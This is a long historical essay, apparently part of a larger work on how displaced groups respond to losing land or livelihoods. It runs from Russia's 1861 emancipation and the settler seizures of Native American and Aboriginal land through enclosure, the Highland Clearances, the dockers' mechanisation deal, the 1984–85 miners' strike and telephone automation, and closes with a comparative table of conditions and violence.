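In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million serfs, who had been bound to nobles' estates. He hoped to prevent a peasant revolution, but he also had reason to fear the nobles. Nobles had murdered his grandfather Paul I in 1801, partly because Paul had tried to guarantee serfs a minimum of land. Alexander's nobles protected themselves without a coup. They had no armies of their own, and many had mortgaged their serfs to state banks, but the government needed them to carry out the reform.

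The serfs gained personal freedom at once but had to pay for land they considered theirs. Where a landowner agreed to sell, the state paid him most of the price in bonds and collected the money from the peasants over 49 years. The peasants in each village were jointly responsible for the debt, and nobody could leave without paying off a share. The government had too few surveyors and officials to divide the land itself, so it let landowners draft the charters that set each village's land and dues. Many landowners kept the best fields and moved peasants to worse ones. Nobles also served as the arbitrators who checked the charters, and those who sided with peasants faced complaints and threats. By early 1863, about half of the 73,195 charters in force had no peasant signature.

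In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) tested whether Russia's 1861 emancipation of the serfs reduced peasant unrest. They used a chronicle compiled by Soviet historians to count 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871. They compared the change among serfs with the change among peasants on state and royal land, whom the reform did not directly affect. This comparison helps account for bad harvests or increased official reporting, which should have affected the figures for both groups.

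In 1861 and 1862, refusals by former serfs to work, pay dues or accept the new terms rose by 720 per cent from their average over the previous decade. Refusals by other peasants showed no statistically significant change. Theft and violence by former serfs roughly quadrupled, but from a lower level. Each province had about eight more refusals a year and two more cases of theft or violence, so most of the additional unrest was nonviolent. The army nevertheless used more than 80 regiments to suppress it.

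The chronicle may exaggerate the increase, because officials began reporting on peasant affairs more often in 1858. When Finkel and colleagues used only data from 1858 to 1862, the estimate fell by about a fifth. They found the same pattern in records mainly from the political police. The other peasants are an imperfect comparison, since they appear in the chronicle only about one-eleventh as often as serfs throughout the period. But the recorded motives support the finding. Of the 387 disturbances connected with liberation during those two years, 350 were protests against its terms. Such protests were more common where fertile soil made the land more valuable.

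By 1863 unrest had fallen back to about its earlier level, perhaps because of the troops and perhaps because less was left to negotiate. The charters fixed property rights for years, so neither side had much reason to fear that the other would soon revise them, but this also made their terms worth fighting over. A guarantee can reassure the group that benefits from it while giving everyone else a reason to resist before it takes effect. Finkel and Gehlbach, in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, report that reforms in revolutionary France and the Ottoman Empire also provoked unrest among people who stood to benefit.

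### Why only the American owners went to war

| | Payment to owners | Owners' weight in the state | Where owners were | Means of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies | £20 million and forced labour | A lobby in Parliament, weaker after 1832 | Scattered colonies, with many in Britain | Few, and dependent on British troops |
| American South | Small wartime offers, only to loyal areas | Control of state governments, but declining federal power | One continuous block of states | State militias and a white majority |
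| Brazil | None in 1888 | Large but divided | Mostly the coffee provinces | Few, with an unsympathetic army |
| Russia | State bonds, repaid by peasants | Essential to local government | Estates across the empire | None apart from the tsar's army |

Unlike owners elsewhere, American owners had both a strong reason to fear the national government and the means to fight it. They controlled governments that could raise taxes and troops across a large territory, and they could recruit from millions of white southerners who owned no slaves. Owners elsewhere needed the central government's soldiers to protect them from the people they exploited. Payment alone can't explain why American owners fought and the others didn't, because Brazilian owners stayed peaceful without it and Delaware's owners turned it down. Regional concentration can't explain it either, since most of Brazil's remaining enslaved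 people lived in three neighbouring provinces. But with only four cases, and several conditions changing together, we can't tell how much each one mattered.

A peaceful settlement can be unjust to the people it leaves out. The British and Russian governments avoided a war with the owners partly by making the people they freed provide labour or money. A working paper by Brundage argues that British compensation helped Caribbean owners keep their plantations and political power, and links larger payments to lower incomes in 2019. The result is tentative because the method relies on differences in population density, which could have influenced incomes in other ways. The cost to British taxpayers is better documented. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* notes that the government did not finish repaying the debt until 2015, by which time the taxpayers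 repaying it included descendants of the people the Act had left uncompensated.

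## What happened to peoples whose land was wanted but not their labour?

Enslaved people could disrupt an economy that depended on their work, as they did in Brazil by leaving the plantations of São Paulo. Foragers whose land farmers wanted, and Native Americans and Aboriginal Australians whose land settlers wanted, mostly lacked this leverage. The newcomers could manage without their labour, much as an economy run by AI might manage without most people's. These are the hardest cases for the acceptance claim, and accounts of peaceful decline usually omit them.

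### Foragers and the first farmers

Farming began spreading into Europe from Anatolia about 8,600 years ago. Ancient DNA indicates that migrating farmers mostly brought it with them, and that few foragers took it up on their own. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newcomers replaced 70 to 100 per cent of local ancestry across most of the continent between 6500 and 4000 BC.

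In Denmark, farmers replaced foragers abruptly. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that the foragers had been a stable population for about 4,500 years. Then, around 5,900 years ago, people of Anatolian descent arrived, and the main source of protein switched from the sea to the land. Only some of the later farmers had any ancestry from the local foragers, and it was usually less than a tenth of their total ancestry. Allentoft and colleagues write that they do not know how the foragers disappeared.

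A few foragers joined the farmers or at least ate their food. Dragsholm Man had forager ancestry but a farmer's diet and grave goods. The archaeology news site Ancient Herald (2026) describes a man buried in a shell heap who in his teens began eating food from the land, probably produced by farmers. *Vittrup Man* (Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) describes another man, who grew up among fishing people and moved to a farming society in his late teens. He died violently between 3300 and 3100 BC, probably as a sacrifice. These three cases are too few to show what happened to most foragers.

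A lack of forager ancestry also doesn't prove that farmers killed the foragers. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the spread of farming into central Europe and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes. In the simulations that fitted best, the farmers' breeding population was about five times the foragers', and the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. They rarely interbred at first but did so more over the generations. If every forager in a district had married into a farming population five times as large, the combined population's descendants would have had only about one-sixth forager ancestry. A small group can therefore leave little genetic trace without having been massacred. But the model does not distinguish killing from other kinds of competition,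 so it can't rule out violence.

Forager ancestry lasted longest in the places least suited to farming. Olalde and colleagues studied 112 people from the rivers, coasts and wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, where early farming methods worked poorly. Foragers still accounted for about half of the ancestry there some three thousand years after their share had dwindled in most of Europe. All 43 of the earlier men had male lineages typical of foragers, while most of the female lineages came from farmers. Forager communities had apparently taken in farming women and learned from them.

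Injuries to skeletons are better evidence of violence, though they seldom show who caused it. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports head injuries in about 11 per cent of people from farming societies in six regions, and fatal ones in about 3 per cent. The figure for earlier foragers may be nearer 2 per cent, but it comes from about 2,000 mostly fragmentary burials, and nobody knows how many had a surviving skull. The victims of the known massacres in central Europe were themselves farmers. In one German mass grave, described in *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave*, almost all the dead were men from elsewhere who had been struck on the back of the head. This looks more like the execution of captives than a fight over hunting grounds.

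A massacre at a cave in the Spanish Pyrenees is a better candidate for forager resistance. Around 5300 BC, attackers killed at least nine early farmers there, four of them children. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* (Alt, Tejedor Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the killers were either foragers defending their territory or rival farmers who wanted the same summer pasture, but doesn't settle which. The shift to farming was one of the largest economic transitions in history, but it can't serve as evidence for or against the acceptance claim because nobody knows whether the foragers fought.

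### Resistance to settlers in North America

The record is much fuller for North America, where many Native nations fought and some won. The new United States had little money and almost no army, and by 1790 its government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against intruding settlers than risk war with the nations whose land they had entered.

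But the government could not control its own citizens. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar's soldiers evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more arrived. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance. In 1791 Native forces killed more than 600 American soldiers in what is now Ohio. A better-trained American army defeated them in 1794, and the next year Native nations gave up most of Ohio. The commitment problem was worse here than in the simple bargaining model, because even a sincere promise by American leaders did not bind the settlers.

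Later victories were also temporary. The Seminole of Florida fought from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost the United States at least $30 million. A few hundred Seminole avoided removal, but the army sent several thousand west. On the northern plains, the Lakota and their allies forced the army to abandon three forts in 1868. The resulting treaty guaranteed them the Black Hills and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign before they could lose any more land. Prospectors found gold in the hills in 1874. After another war, in which the Lakota destroyed much of a cavalry regiment, Congress withheld food rations to make them give up the hills. Officials collected signatures from only about a tenth of the men, but Congress took the land in 1877.

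Disease killed far more Native Americans than battle did. The total population loss is uncertain, because estimates of the population north of Mexico before Europeans arrived range from about 1 million to 18 million. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in the United States. The Mandan of the upper Missouri were at peace with the United States when smallpox killed about nine in ten of them in 1837. Epidemics also weakened the survivors' ability to resist, so a people could decline without fighting a war or accepting the loss of their land.

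California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger caused most of the deaths, but the historian Benjamin Madley counted at least 9,000 killings by militias, soldiers and settlers. State and federal governments paid for much of this killing by reimbursing many of the militias' expenses. Much of the violence was one-sided, so it wouldn't appear in a list of armed conflicts.

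### How the terms of treaties changed

*U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (Spirling, 2012) traces Native nations' loss of bargaining power through the texts of almost 600 agreements with the United States from 1784 to 1911, including some that never took effect. Spirling used software to measure how similar the texts were to one another, and found that they differed mainly along a single scale. Known examples showed that the scale ran from milder treaties to those that required Native nations to give up land and resources on harsh terms.

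In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a summary of his research, Spirling dates the decisive shift in treaty terms to the 1820s, when the United States was becoming much stronger than the nations it dealt with. Historians often treat 1871 as the turning point. Congress ended formal treaty-making that year, after the United States had ratified about 368 treaties (*1871*, American Indian magazine), but Spirling found that this made little difference to the terms. He concludes that institutional rules matter little to the weaker side when the other has overwhelming power.

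Native sellers' terms got worse even though the growing demand for land should have raised its price. The bargaining model predicts this for a side that is losing strength. Settlement increased the pressure to sell. Native nations were more likely to cede land in a county once even a small number of settlers lived in the next one.

Spirling's method can't separate the effect of military strength from everything else that changed around that time. Native nations had lost British support after the War of 1812, cotton had made southern land more valuable, and in 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could sell land only to the government. The scale also measures only what the treaties promised, so a treaty counts as generous even if settlers ignored it.

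### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted workers

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that some colonists preserved the societies they conquered because they needed local labour, while others destroyed them because they wanted the land. British rulers in India, for example, relied on Indians to grow crops, pay taxes and serve in the army. Settlers in Australia wanted land, and its inhabitants were in their way. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) called this kind of colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". By elimination he meant anything that ended a people's existence as a separate society with a claim to the land, including taking children from their families and dividing communal land into private plots, as well as killing and expulsion.

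In much of Australian history, colonists wanted Aboriginal peoples' land but not their labour. The British government made no treaties with them. In Tasmania, Aboriginal groups killed more than 200 colonists between 1824 and 1831 and lost several times as many of their own people. In 1830 the governor sent a line of about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal groups out, but the men captured only two people. A government agent then persuaded most of the remaining groups to surrender, apparently by promising that they could later return home. The government instead held about 200 of them on an island, where most died. Researchers at the University of Newcastle have mapped more than 400 massacres on the mainland up to 1930, in which colonists killed over 10,000 Aboriginal people.

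Wolfe's distinction is less clear where settlers wanted both land and labour. The historian Robin Kelley pointed to South Africa, where white settlers took most of the land and then depended on Black workers for their mines and farms. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal stockmen, many of whom received little more than rations. In 1966 Gurindji workers at the Wave Hill station went on strike over wages and conditions, and soon demanded their land as well. In 1975 the government gave them a lease on part of it. This case complicates Wolfe's categories but supports his reasoning, because the strikers had leverage that the Tasmanians had lacked.

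Other critics argue that Wolfe's theory makes the outcome seem inevitable and treats settlers and natives as uniform blocs. Native communities in Michigan are a counterexample. When officials urged them to leave in the 1830s, they replied, "We do not wish to go West: we object to it entirely." Only 651 of about 8,000 people went. Some of the others used money from earlier land sales to buy plots at public auctions. Their refusal probably worked because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than land in Georgia, much as the Rhine wetlands had protected foragers.

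### Enclosure and the Highland Clearances

British landowners also removed people from land they wanted for other uses, but these people were subjects of the same state, and officials did not regard them as foreign enemies. In England, enclosure turned open fields and commons, where villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel, into private farms. The largest revolts came early. In 1549 about 16,000 people camped outside Norwich after tearing down fences, and a royal army killed as many as 3,000 of them. In 1607 crowds levelled hedges across the Midlands until local gentry killed about 50 people at Newton in Northamptonshire.

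Parliament passed more than 4,000 enclosure acts between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Villagers protested on a smaller scale, sending petitions, obstructing surveyors and burning fence posts. An act usually needed the support of the owners of at least three-quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could overrule everyone else. Villagers with a legal right to the common received a plot or some money, while those who had used it only by custom often got nothing. But farmers still needed people to plant hedges and bring in the harvest, so most of the poor stayed on as wage labourers. This left some of them more exposed to losing work when threshing machines arrived.

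In the Scottish Highlands, landlords began replacing small tenants with sheep in the later eighteenth century. At first, many landlords still wanted the tenants' labour. They moved families to the coast to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed used in making soap and glass, and supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. The price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, and the potato crop failed in 1846. Landlords who no longer needed the tenants' labour began paying them to leave. With help from an emigration society, they sent about 16,000 Highlanders overseas in roughly a decade, some under threat of eviction.

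Highlanders resisted, but seldom on a large scale. In 1792 men in Ross-shire tried to drive the sheep out of the county, and soldiers stopped them. Later crowds, often led by women, burned eviction notices and threw stones at the officers who brought them. Historians have found several dozen such incidents, most of which ended when police or troops arrived. Many Highlanders could emigrate, an option Native Americans and Aboriginal Australians did not have. But the emigrants often settled on Indigenous land, which displaced more people. Some families evicted from Sutherland in 1813 went to the Red River, in what is now Manitoba. In 1816 Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, killed about 20 colonists in a battle there.

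### Quiet, consent and early agreements

The Highlanders were quiet for a long time, but they revolted when they gained allies and votes, which suggests they had not accepted the Clearances as fair. In 1882 crofters (small tenants) on the island of Skye fought police over lost grazing land, and others refused to pay rent. They had seen Irish tenants win concessions. The reform of 1884 gave many crofters the vote, and in 1885 they elected several members of Parliament. A law passed in 1886 protected them from eviction and allowed a commission to lower their rents, but it came too late for those who had already left.

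In other places people stayed quiet because they had already lost or because they hoped the law would protect them. The surviving Tasmanians surrendered after most of their people had died. The Cherokee had lived at peace with the United States for decades, adopted a written constitution and taken their case to the Supreme Court. In 1832 the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. A small faction then signed a treaty giving up the land, over the objections of the Cherokee government. In 1838 the army forced out about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 died.

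Treaties had guaranteed Cherokee land since the 1780s, but these early agreements gave little protection as the United States kept growing stronger. In some counties, Native nations had to give up land in as many as five separate transactions. In California, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties in 1851, ceding about 66 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land they had expected to keep.

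Some agreements became valuable more than a century later, when courts were willing to enforce them. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to catch up to half of the salmon in their traditional fishing grounds. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Lakota and other Sioux for the loss of the Black Hills. The tribes have refused the money, which has since grown to more than $1 billion, because they want the land back.

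## How did workers respond to job losses in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries?

Workers in rich countries lost jobs to machines and foreign competition throughout the twentieth century, but they were in a stronger position than the peoples whom settlers drove off their land. Most could vote, many belonged to legal unions, and for much of the century other employers wanted their labour. Some very large job losses caused little violence, while smaller losses in British coal mining led to a year of conflict.

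### Leaving the farm

Farming lost far more workers than any other occupation. In 1900 it employed 41 per cent of American workers. That share fell to 21.5 per cent in 1930, 16 in 1945, 4 in 1970 and 1.9 in 2000 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). The number of people living on farms peaked at 32.5 million in 1916 and had fallen to about 4.5 million by 2017 (Pardey and Alston, 2021, *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*). Most of this fall came after 1940 (*Historical Statistics of the United States*).

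Few of the people who left farming lost a job on a particular day. More often a couple retired, their children had already moved to town, and a neighbour with a tractor took over the land. Families could also leave farming gradually. About 30 per cent of farmers had work off the farm in 1930, and 93 per cent of farm households had some income from elsewhere by 2002. Farm families had once earned less than the national average, but by 2002 they earned nearly $8,000 more. That figure covers only families that still had farms, so it excludes those whose farms had failed.

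American farmers protested in 1932 and 1933, when crop prices had collapsed and they had little chance of finding other work because about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Farmers in Iowa and neighbouring states blocked roads to keep food off the market, and crowds intimidated bidders at auctions of farms whose owners could not pay their debts.

In 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which supported crop prices and paid farmers to produce less. Dimitri and colleagues note that it helped win rural and southern support for Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Farmers were still more than a fifth of the workforce, so their votes gave them leverage. The payments began as an emergency measure but continued in various forms for the rest of the century. Dimitri and colleagues think the payments probably slowed the movement out of farming but did not reverse it.

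The policy did less for people who farmed other people's land. Southern landlords who were paid to grow less cotton evicted many of their tenants and sharecroppers, and most of the Black families among them could not vote. Later, places that were far from growing cities or had long been poor gained least from the new jobs outside farming.

Farming's share of the workforce fell by three-quarters between 1945 and 1970, much faster than it had before the protests of 1932 and 1933, but there was no unrest on that scale in those years. By then factories and offices were hiring. The farmers of the early 1930s had suddenly lost income when few other jobs were available, much as the Lancashire weavers had in 1826.

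### The dockers who sold their work rules

Dockers on the American west coast were a small group, but they could stop most of the trade through its ports. After a violent strike in 1934, their union, the ILWU, gained control over hiring. It then built up rules that limited the size of loads, fixed the number of men in a gang and sometimes made dockers handle the same cargo twice. These rules preserved jobs, and the employers wanted to end them.

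In October 1960 the dockers' union, the ILWU, agreed to give up most of its work rules. *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (ILWU, 1960) let employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need, as long as they did not overwork individual dockers or make the job less safe. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. The fund would provide benefits such as early pensions and guarantee a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced the work, but not if trade fell for other reasons.

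The agreement gave each side a way to punish the other for breaking its word. Employers paid in instalments, so the union could still cause trouble if the payments stopped. If dockers walked out in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day, roughly one day's share of the annual payment. An arbitrator settled disputes, and the dockers had to keep working in the meantime. The landowners in the bargaining example had no arbitrator to hold the manufacturers to their promises.

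The benefits covered only men already fully registered. Casual workers got nothing from the fund, and neither did young men who might have become dockers if the ports had kept hiring at the old rate. The union protected its members partly by disadvantaging these two groups, who had no say in the deal.

The Vietnam War brought so much trade that employers hardly needed to pay the guarantee of 35 paid hours a week. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, reports that $13 million had accumulated by 1966, and that the union voted to pay each of about 10,000 full-time dockers a $1,200 bonus. The next contract raised wages and retirement payments but dropped the guarantee. Dockers soon missed it, because shipping containers greatly reduced the work. They struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972 and won a new pay guarantee.

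The union made another such bargain in 2008. According to the employers' account in Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, it accepted automated terminals in exchange for substantial benefits. Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* reports that full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024. Employers have an interest in advertising high pay, and the average leaves out casual workers. Even so, the dockers did well. They never kept the machines out permanently, but for more than sixty years they were able to get compensation for accepting them.

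### The British miners' strike

British miners had accepted much larger job losses than the ones they later fought. Between 1958 and 1967 the industry's workforce halved with the union's co-operation. The National Coal Board, which ran the state-owned mines, transferred many men to other pits, and unemployment was only around 2 per cent, so others could find work outside mining.

The miners won large pay rises by striking in 1972 and 1974, and the second strike helped to bring down a Conservative government. In February 1981 the threat of another strike made Margaret Thatcher's government withdraw a plan to close 23 pits, because the country had only about six weeks' supply of coal. But the Board still closed most of those pits one by one and cut 41,000 jobs by March 1984, while the government stockpiled enough coal to last at least six months.

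In March 1984 the Board proposed to close more loss-making pits. The energy secretary, Peter Walker (1984), wrote to colleagues that the workforce would fall from about 186,000 to 166,000 in a year. He said the 20 worst pits produced coal at £89 a tonne and the 20 best at £28. The Board expected to avoid compulsory redundancies, as it had the year before, when a similar number of men had left. It offered jobs at other pits to men who wanted to stay, and £1,000 for each year of service to men under 50 who agreed to leave. Including statutory redundancy pay, a man of 40 who had started at 16 would get £26,755, which was nearly three times the amount under the old terms and more than three years' average pay. A minister told the House of Lords that a man of 54 could get over £24,000 and, while unemployed, about £80 a week until he was 65 (Hansard, 1984).

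These payments were generous to the miners who left, but they did not compensate pit villages for the jobs the miners' sons might have had. Some villages had no other industry for miles, and more than 3 million people in Britain were unemployed. When Parliament debated the payments, Labour's spokesman objected that young miners might have great difficulty finding other work.

The proposal also covered only one year. Cabinet papers released in 2014 show that the Board's chairman, Ian MacGregor, had in mind closing 75 pits over three years and cutting 64,000 jobs. If the union had accepted the first closures, it would have been smaller and weaker when the next ones came. The union's president, Arthur Scargill, had written in 1983 that miners should fight "while we still have the strength". His reasoning is close to what the theory of commitment problems predicts. But the coal stocks had already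 taken away much of the union's leverage, so it was weaker than Scargill thought.

The strike began in Yorkshire on 6 March 1984, and the union never held a national ballot. In eight areas that held their own ballots, about 69 per cent of some 58,500 miners voted against striking, according to the Board's newspaper *Coal News*, archived with Walker's letter. These areas were mostly the less militant coalfields, and Yorkshire, Scotland and South Wales held no individual ballots that spring. In November almost every miner in South Wales was on strike, but only a fifth were in Nottinghamshire, where wages were good and many men thought their pits were safe from closure.

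The strike was mostly a refusal to work, but strikers also fought the police and attacked men who kept working. The police made more than 11,000 arrests. Six people died in connection with the strike, including a taxi driver whom strikers killed as he drove a miner to work. Not all of the violence came from the miners. After a clash at the Orgreave coking plant in June 1984, prosecutors charged 95 people but later dropped every case because the police evidence was unreliable. In 2026 the government opened an inquiry into the clash.

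The miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement. About 49,000 of them had taken voluntary redundancy by October 1986 (Hansard, 1986). The redundancy scheme had 8,050 new beneficiaries in the financial year of the strike, then 35,900 and 33,950 in the next two (Hansard, 1993). Many of these men had probably been on strike against the closures, but they had not been able to save their pits, and the payment was now the best offer they had. Every British pit that was open in 1983 had closed by the end of 2015, including those in Nottinghamshire that had worked through the strike.

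The dockers settled for a fund worth roughly $2,900 per full-time man, far less than many miners could have had, even after inflation, so money alone can't explain why the miners fought. The dockers kept their jobs, and their union could still bargain when the agreement ended, while the miners were offered cash to give up the jobs on which their union's power depended.

### The telephone operators

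Telephone operators were mostly young women who stayed in the job for a few years, whereas miners worked together for decades and lived in the same villages. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 they were about 2 per cent of working women in the United States. They once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). Dial telephones let callers connect themselves, and AT&T introduced them one exchange at a time from the late 1910s until 1978.

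*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied about 2,800 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched. Yet women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as those in similar cities that had not switched. More of them became secretaries and typists, and others took lower-paid jobs, such as serving food. The study found no evidence that wages fell for young women overall.

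The women already working at the switchboards suffered most. Researchers traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees compiled by genealogists to follow them through marriage and changes of name. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and background. After ten years, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected. The family trees cover only some operators, although the researchers weighted their sample to make it more representative.

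This study is about employment rather than protest, but it describes conditions that would have made a revolt hard to organise. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many had little reason to risk a dispute over a job they expected to leave soon. The older women who wanted a career were a minority. In the early 1920s, company-run unions replaced the operators' independent unions. The job losses were also spread over many years. Lawrence, Massachusetts, automated in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

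Earlier unionisation did not prevent automation. Cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have automated by 1940 than otherwise similar cities. This doesn't prove that unions hastened automation, because city size mattered far more and the link with unions was weaker in some tests.

Displaced telephone operators could find work elsewhere in the economy, and the telephone companies helped by asking local businesses to look for openings. In a government survey of 78 displaced women in two cities, 51 were working a year later, though many had been unemployed in between and had taken a pay cut. Adjusting was harder in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand. Operators' chances of finding other work therefore depended on the wider economy, as farmers' chances had.

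### Did votes and welfare replace the riot?

These losses caused less violence than those of the early nineteenth century. One common explanation is that elections, unions and welfare gave workers safer ways to defend themselves. Another is that the losses were smaller or slower. The record of the four occupations supports parts of both.

| Group | Size and speed of loss | Other work | Response |
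|---|---|---|---|
| American farm workers, 1945–1970 | From 16 to 4 per cent of the workforce | Plentiful for most | Most left without violence |
| West-coast dockers, from 1960 | Gradual, as older men left | Guaranteed pay in the same job | Agreement, with a long strike in 1971–72 |
| British miners, 1958–1967 | Half the workforce | Other pits and low unemployment | Co-operation |
| British miners, 1984–1985 | A tenth of the workforce in a year, with more expected | Scarce outside mining | A year-long strike with some violence |
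| Telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Most young operators' jobs in each city | Good for new workers, worse for older operators | Many changed occupation, and some older women stopped working |

The size of the job losses poorly explains when workers resisted. The move out of farming was far larger than the decline of handloom weaving, and the miners co-operated while half their jobs were cut, then fought a later cut of about a tenth. The speed of the losses explains little more. The cut proposed in 1984 was about 11 per cent in a year, compared with an average of 7 per cent a year between 1958 and 1967. But about 20,000 miners had also left the year before, and that had not caused a national strike.

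The availability of other work fits these cases better. It also fits the Swing riots, where Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines were less strongly linked to unrest near manufacturing towns. Yet it can't be the whole explanation. Nottinghamshire miners faced the same national unemployment as those in Yorkshire, but most of them kept working because they did not expect to lose their jobs. The union had also changed since the 1960s, electing more militant leaders and learning from two successful strikes.

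Votes helped most when a government needed them. American farmers won price supports from a president who wanted their backing. British miners could vote, but the Conservatives had won a large majority in 1983 without relying on mining areas. Scargill called for opposition outside Parliament, saying a minority of voters had elected the government. A group that expects to keep losing elections has less reason to rely on them. Daniel Ziblatt made a similar argument about landowners without a strong party.

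The British miners' strike of 1984–85 was much less deadly than earlier conflicts. It lasted a year and involved more than 140,000 miners, and six people died. The Lyon silk weavers' rising of 1831 killed well over a hundred in a few days. Legal unions and government support for poor families probably made a difference, as did a large civilian police force that could contain crowds without the army. Workers were also richer and had more to lose. All these things changed over the same period, so comparing the two centuries can't show how much each one mattered.

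Election results offer another way to study how people respond to job losses. *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, examines how competition from Chinese imports affected American elections. Such research can test whether places that lost more jobs voted differently, but it can't show that voting replaced violence, because those places might have stayed peaceful without elections. District results also don't show which voters changed their minds. In 1831 farm labourers rioted but their better-off neighbours cast the votes, and in a modern town the voters who react to a factory closure may be people who still have jobs and fear losing them.

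A protest vote is not always a sign of accommodation, either. Displaced workers may vote for a party that offers retraining or pensions, to bargain over the terms of their decline, but they may also vote for one that promises to restrict its opponents' rights. Many German landowners supported the Nazi Party in the early 1930s without taking up arms themselves, and its rule led to far more violence than a riot would have.

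## Which conditions separated conflict from accommodation?

British miners accepted large job cuts but later fought smaller ones, so a group's circumstances must matter as well as the size of its loss. The table compares twenty cases. Its last column counts only violence by the losing group, so it leaves out massacres of people who did not fight back. The table omits the foragers of Neolithic Europe because nobody knows whether they fought.

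| Case | Speed of loss | Exit option | Compensation | Political voice | Ability to organise and fight | Strength of the state | Highest level of violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knitters and croppers, 1811–16 | Several years | Poor in a wartime slump | None | Almost none | Small skilled trades | Strong | Riot, one murder |
| Handloom weavers, 1800–50 | Decades, with sudden slumps | Factories, for the young | None | Petitions only | Scattered and replaceable | Strong | Riot |
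| English farm labourers, 1830–31 | Gradual, felt each winter | Better near towns | Poor relief | None | Village crowds | Strong | Riot |
| Grand Canal towns, from 1826 | In stages over 30 years | Better on other trade routes | None known | Indirect | Boatmen's association | Weakening | Rebellion |
| British landowners, 1873–1938 | Decades | Other wealth, for the richest | Market price for land | Strong until 1911 | Party and army connections | Strong | Armed threats over Ulster |
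| Prussian Junkers, 1879–1933 | Decades | Limited | Tariffs | Very strong until 1918 | Lobby and army officers | Strong until 1918 | Support for a coup |
| Samurai, 1868–77 | Under ten years | State jobs for about 30 per cent | Bonds | Only for those in office | Trained and armed, but divided | New and untested | Civil war |
| Chinese exam candidates, 1905–11 | One announcement | New schools, for the richer | None | Slight | Educated, few arms | Weak | Rebellion, by a few |
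| West Indian slave owners, 1833–38 | Five years | Many lived in Britain | Cash and forced labour | Shrinking lobby | Dependent on British troops | Strong | Riot |
| American slaveholders, 1860–61 | Feared, not yet begun | Few | None before the war | Strong locally, falling nationally | State governments and militias | Small federal army | Civil war |
| Brazilian slave owners, 1871–88 | 17 years | Immigrant labour, for some | None in 1888 | Strong but divided | Army unsympathetic | Moderate | None on a large scale |
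| Russian serf owners, from 1861 | Two years, then long payments | Kept much of their land | State bonds | Ran local government | No forces of their own | Strong | None |
| Native nations in the United States | Decades, with sudden seizures | Almost none | Small and unreliable | None | Armed nations and alliances | Weak, later overwhelming | War |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians, 1824–31 | Under ten years | None | None | None | Small bands | Strong by comparison | War |
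| Highland tenants, 1790s–1880s | Sudden evictions over decades | Emigration | Fares for some | None until 1884 | Small townships | Strong | Riot |
| American farmers, 1932–33 | About three years | Almost none | None until 1933 | Votes | Local associations | Strong | Riot |
| American farm workers, 1945–70 | 25 years | Plentiful | Price supports for owners | Votes for most | Scattered | Strong | None |
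| West-coast dockers, from 1960 | Gradual | Same job, with guaranteed pay | $29 million fund | Votes and a union | Could close the ports | Strong | None |
| British miners, 1984–85 | A tenth of jobs in a year | Scarce | Redundancy pay | Votes, but in a minority | Large, divided union | Strong | Riot, one killing |
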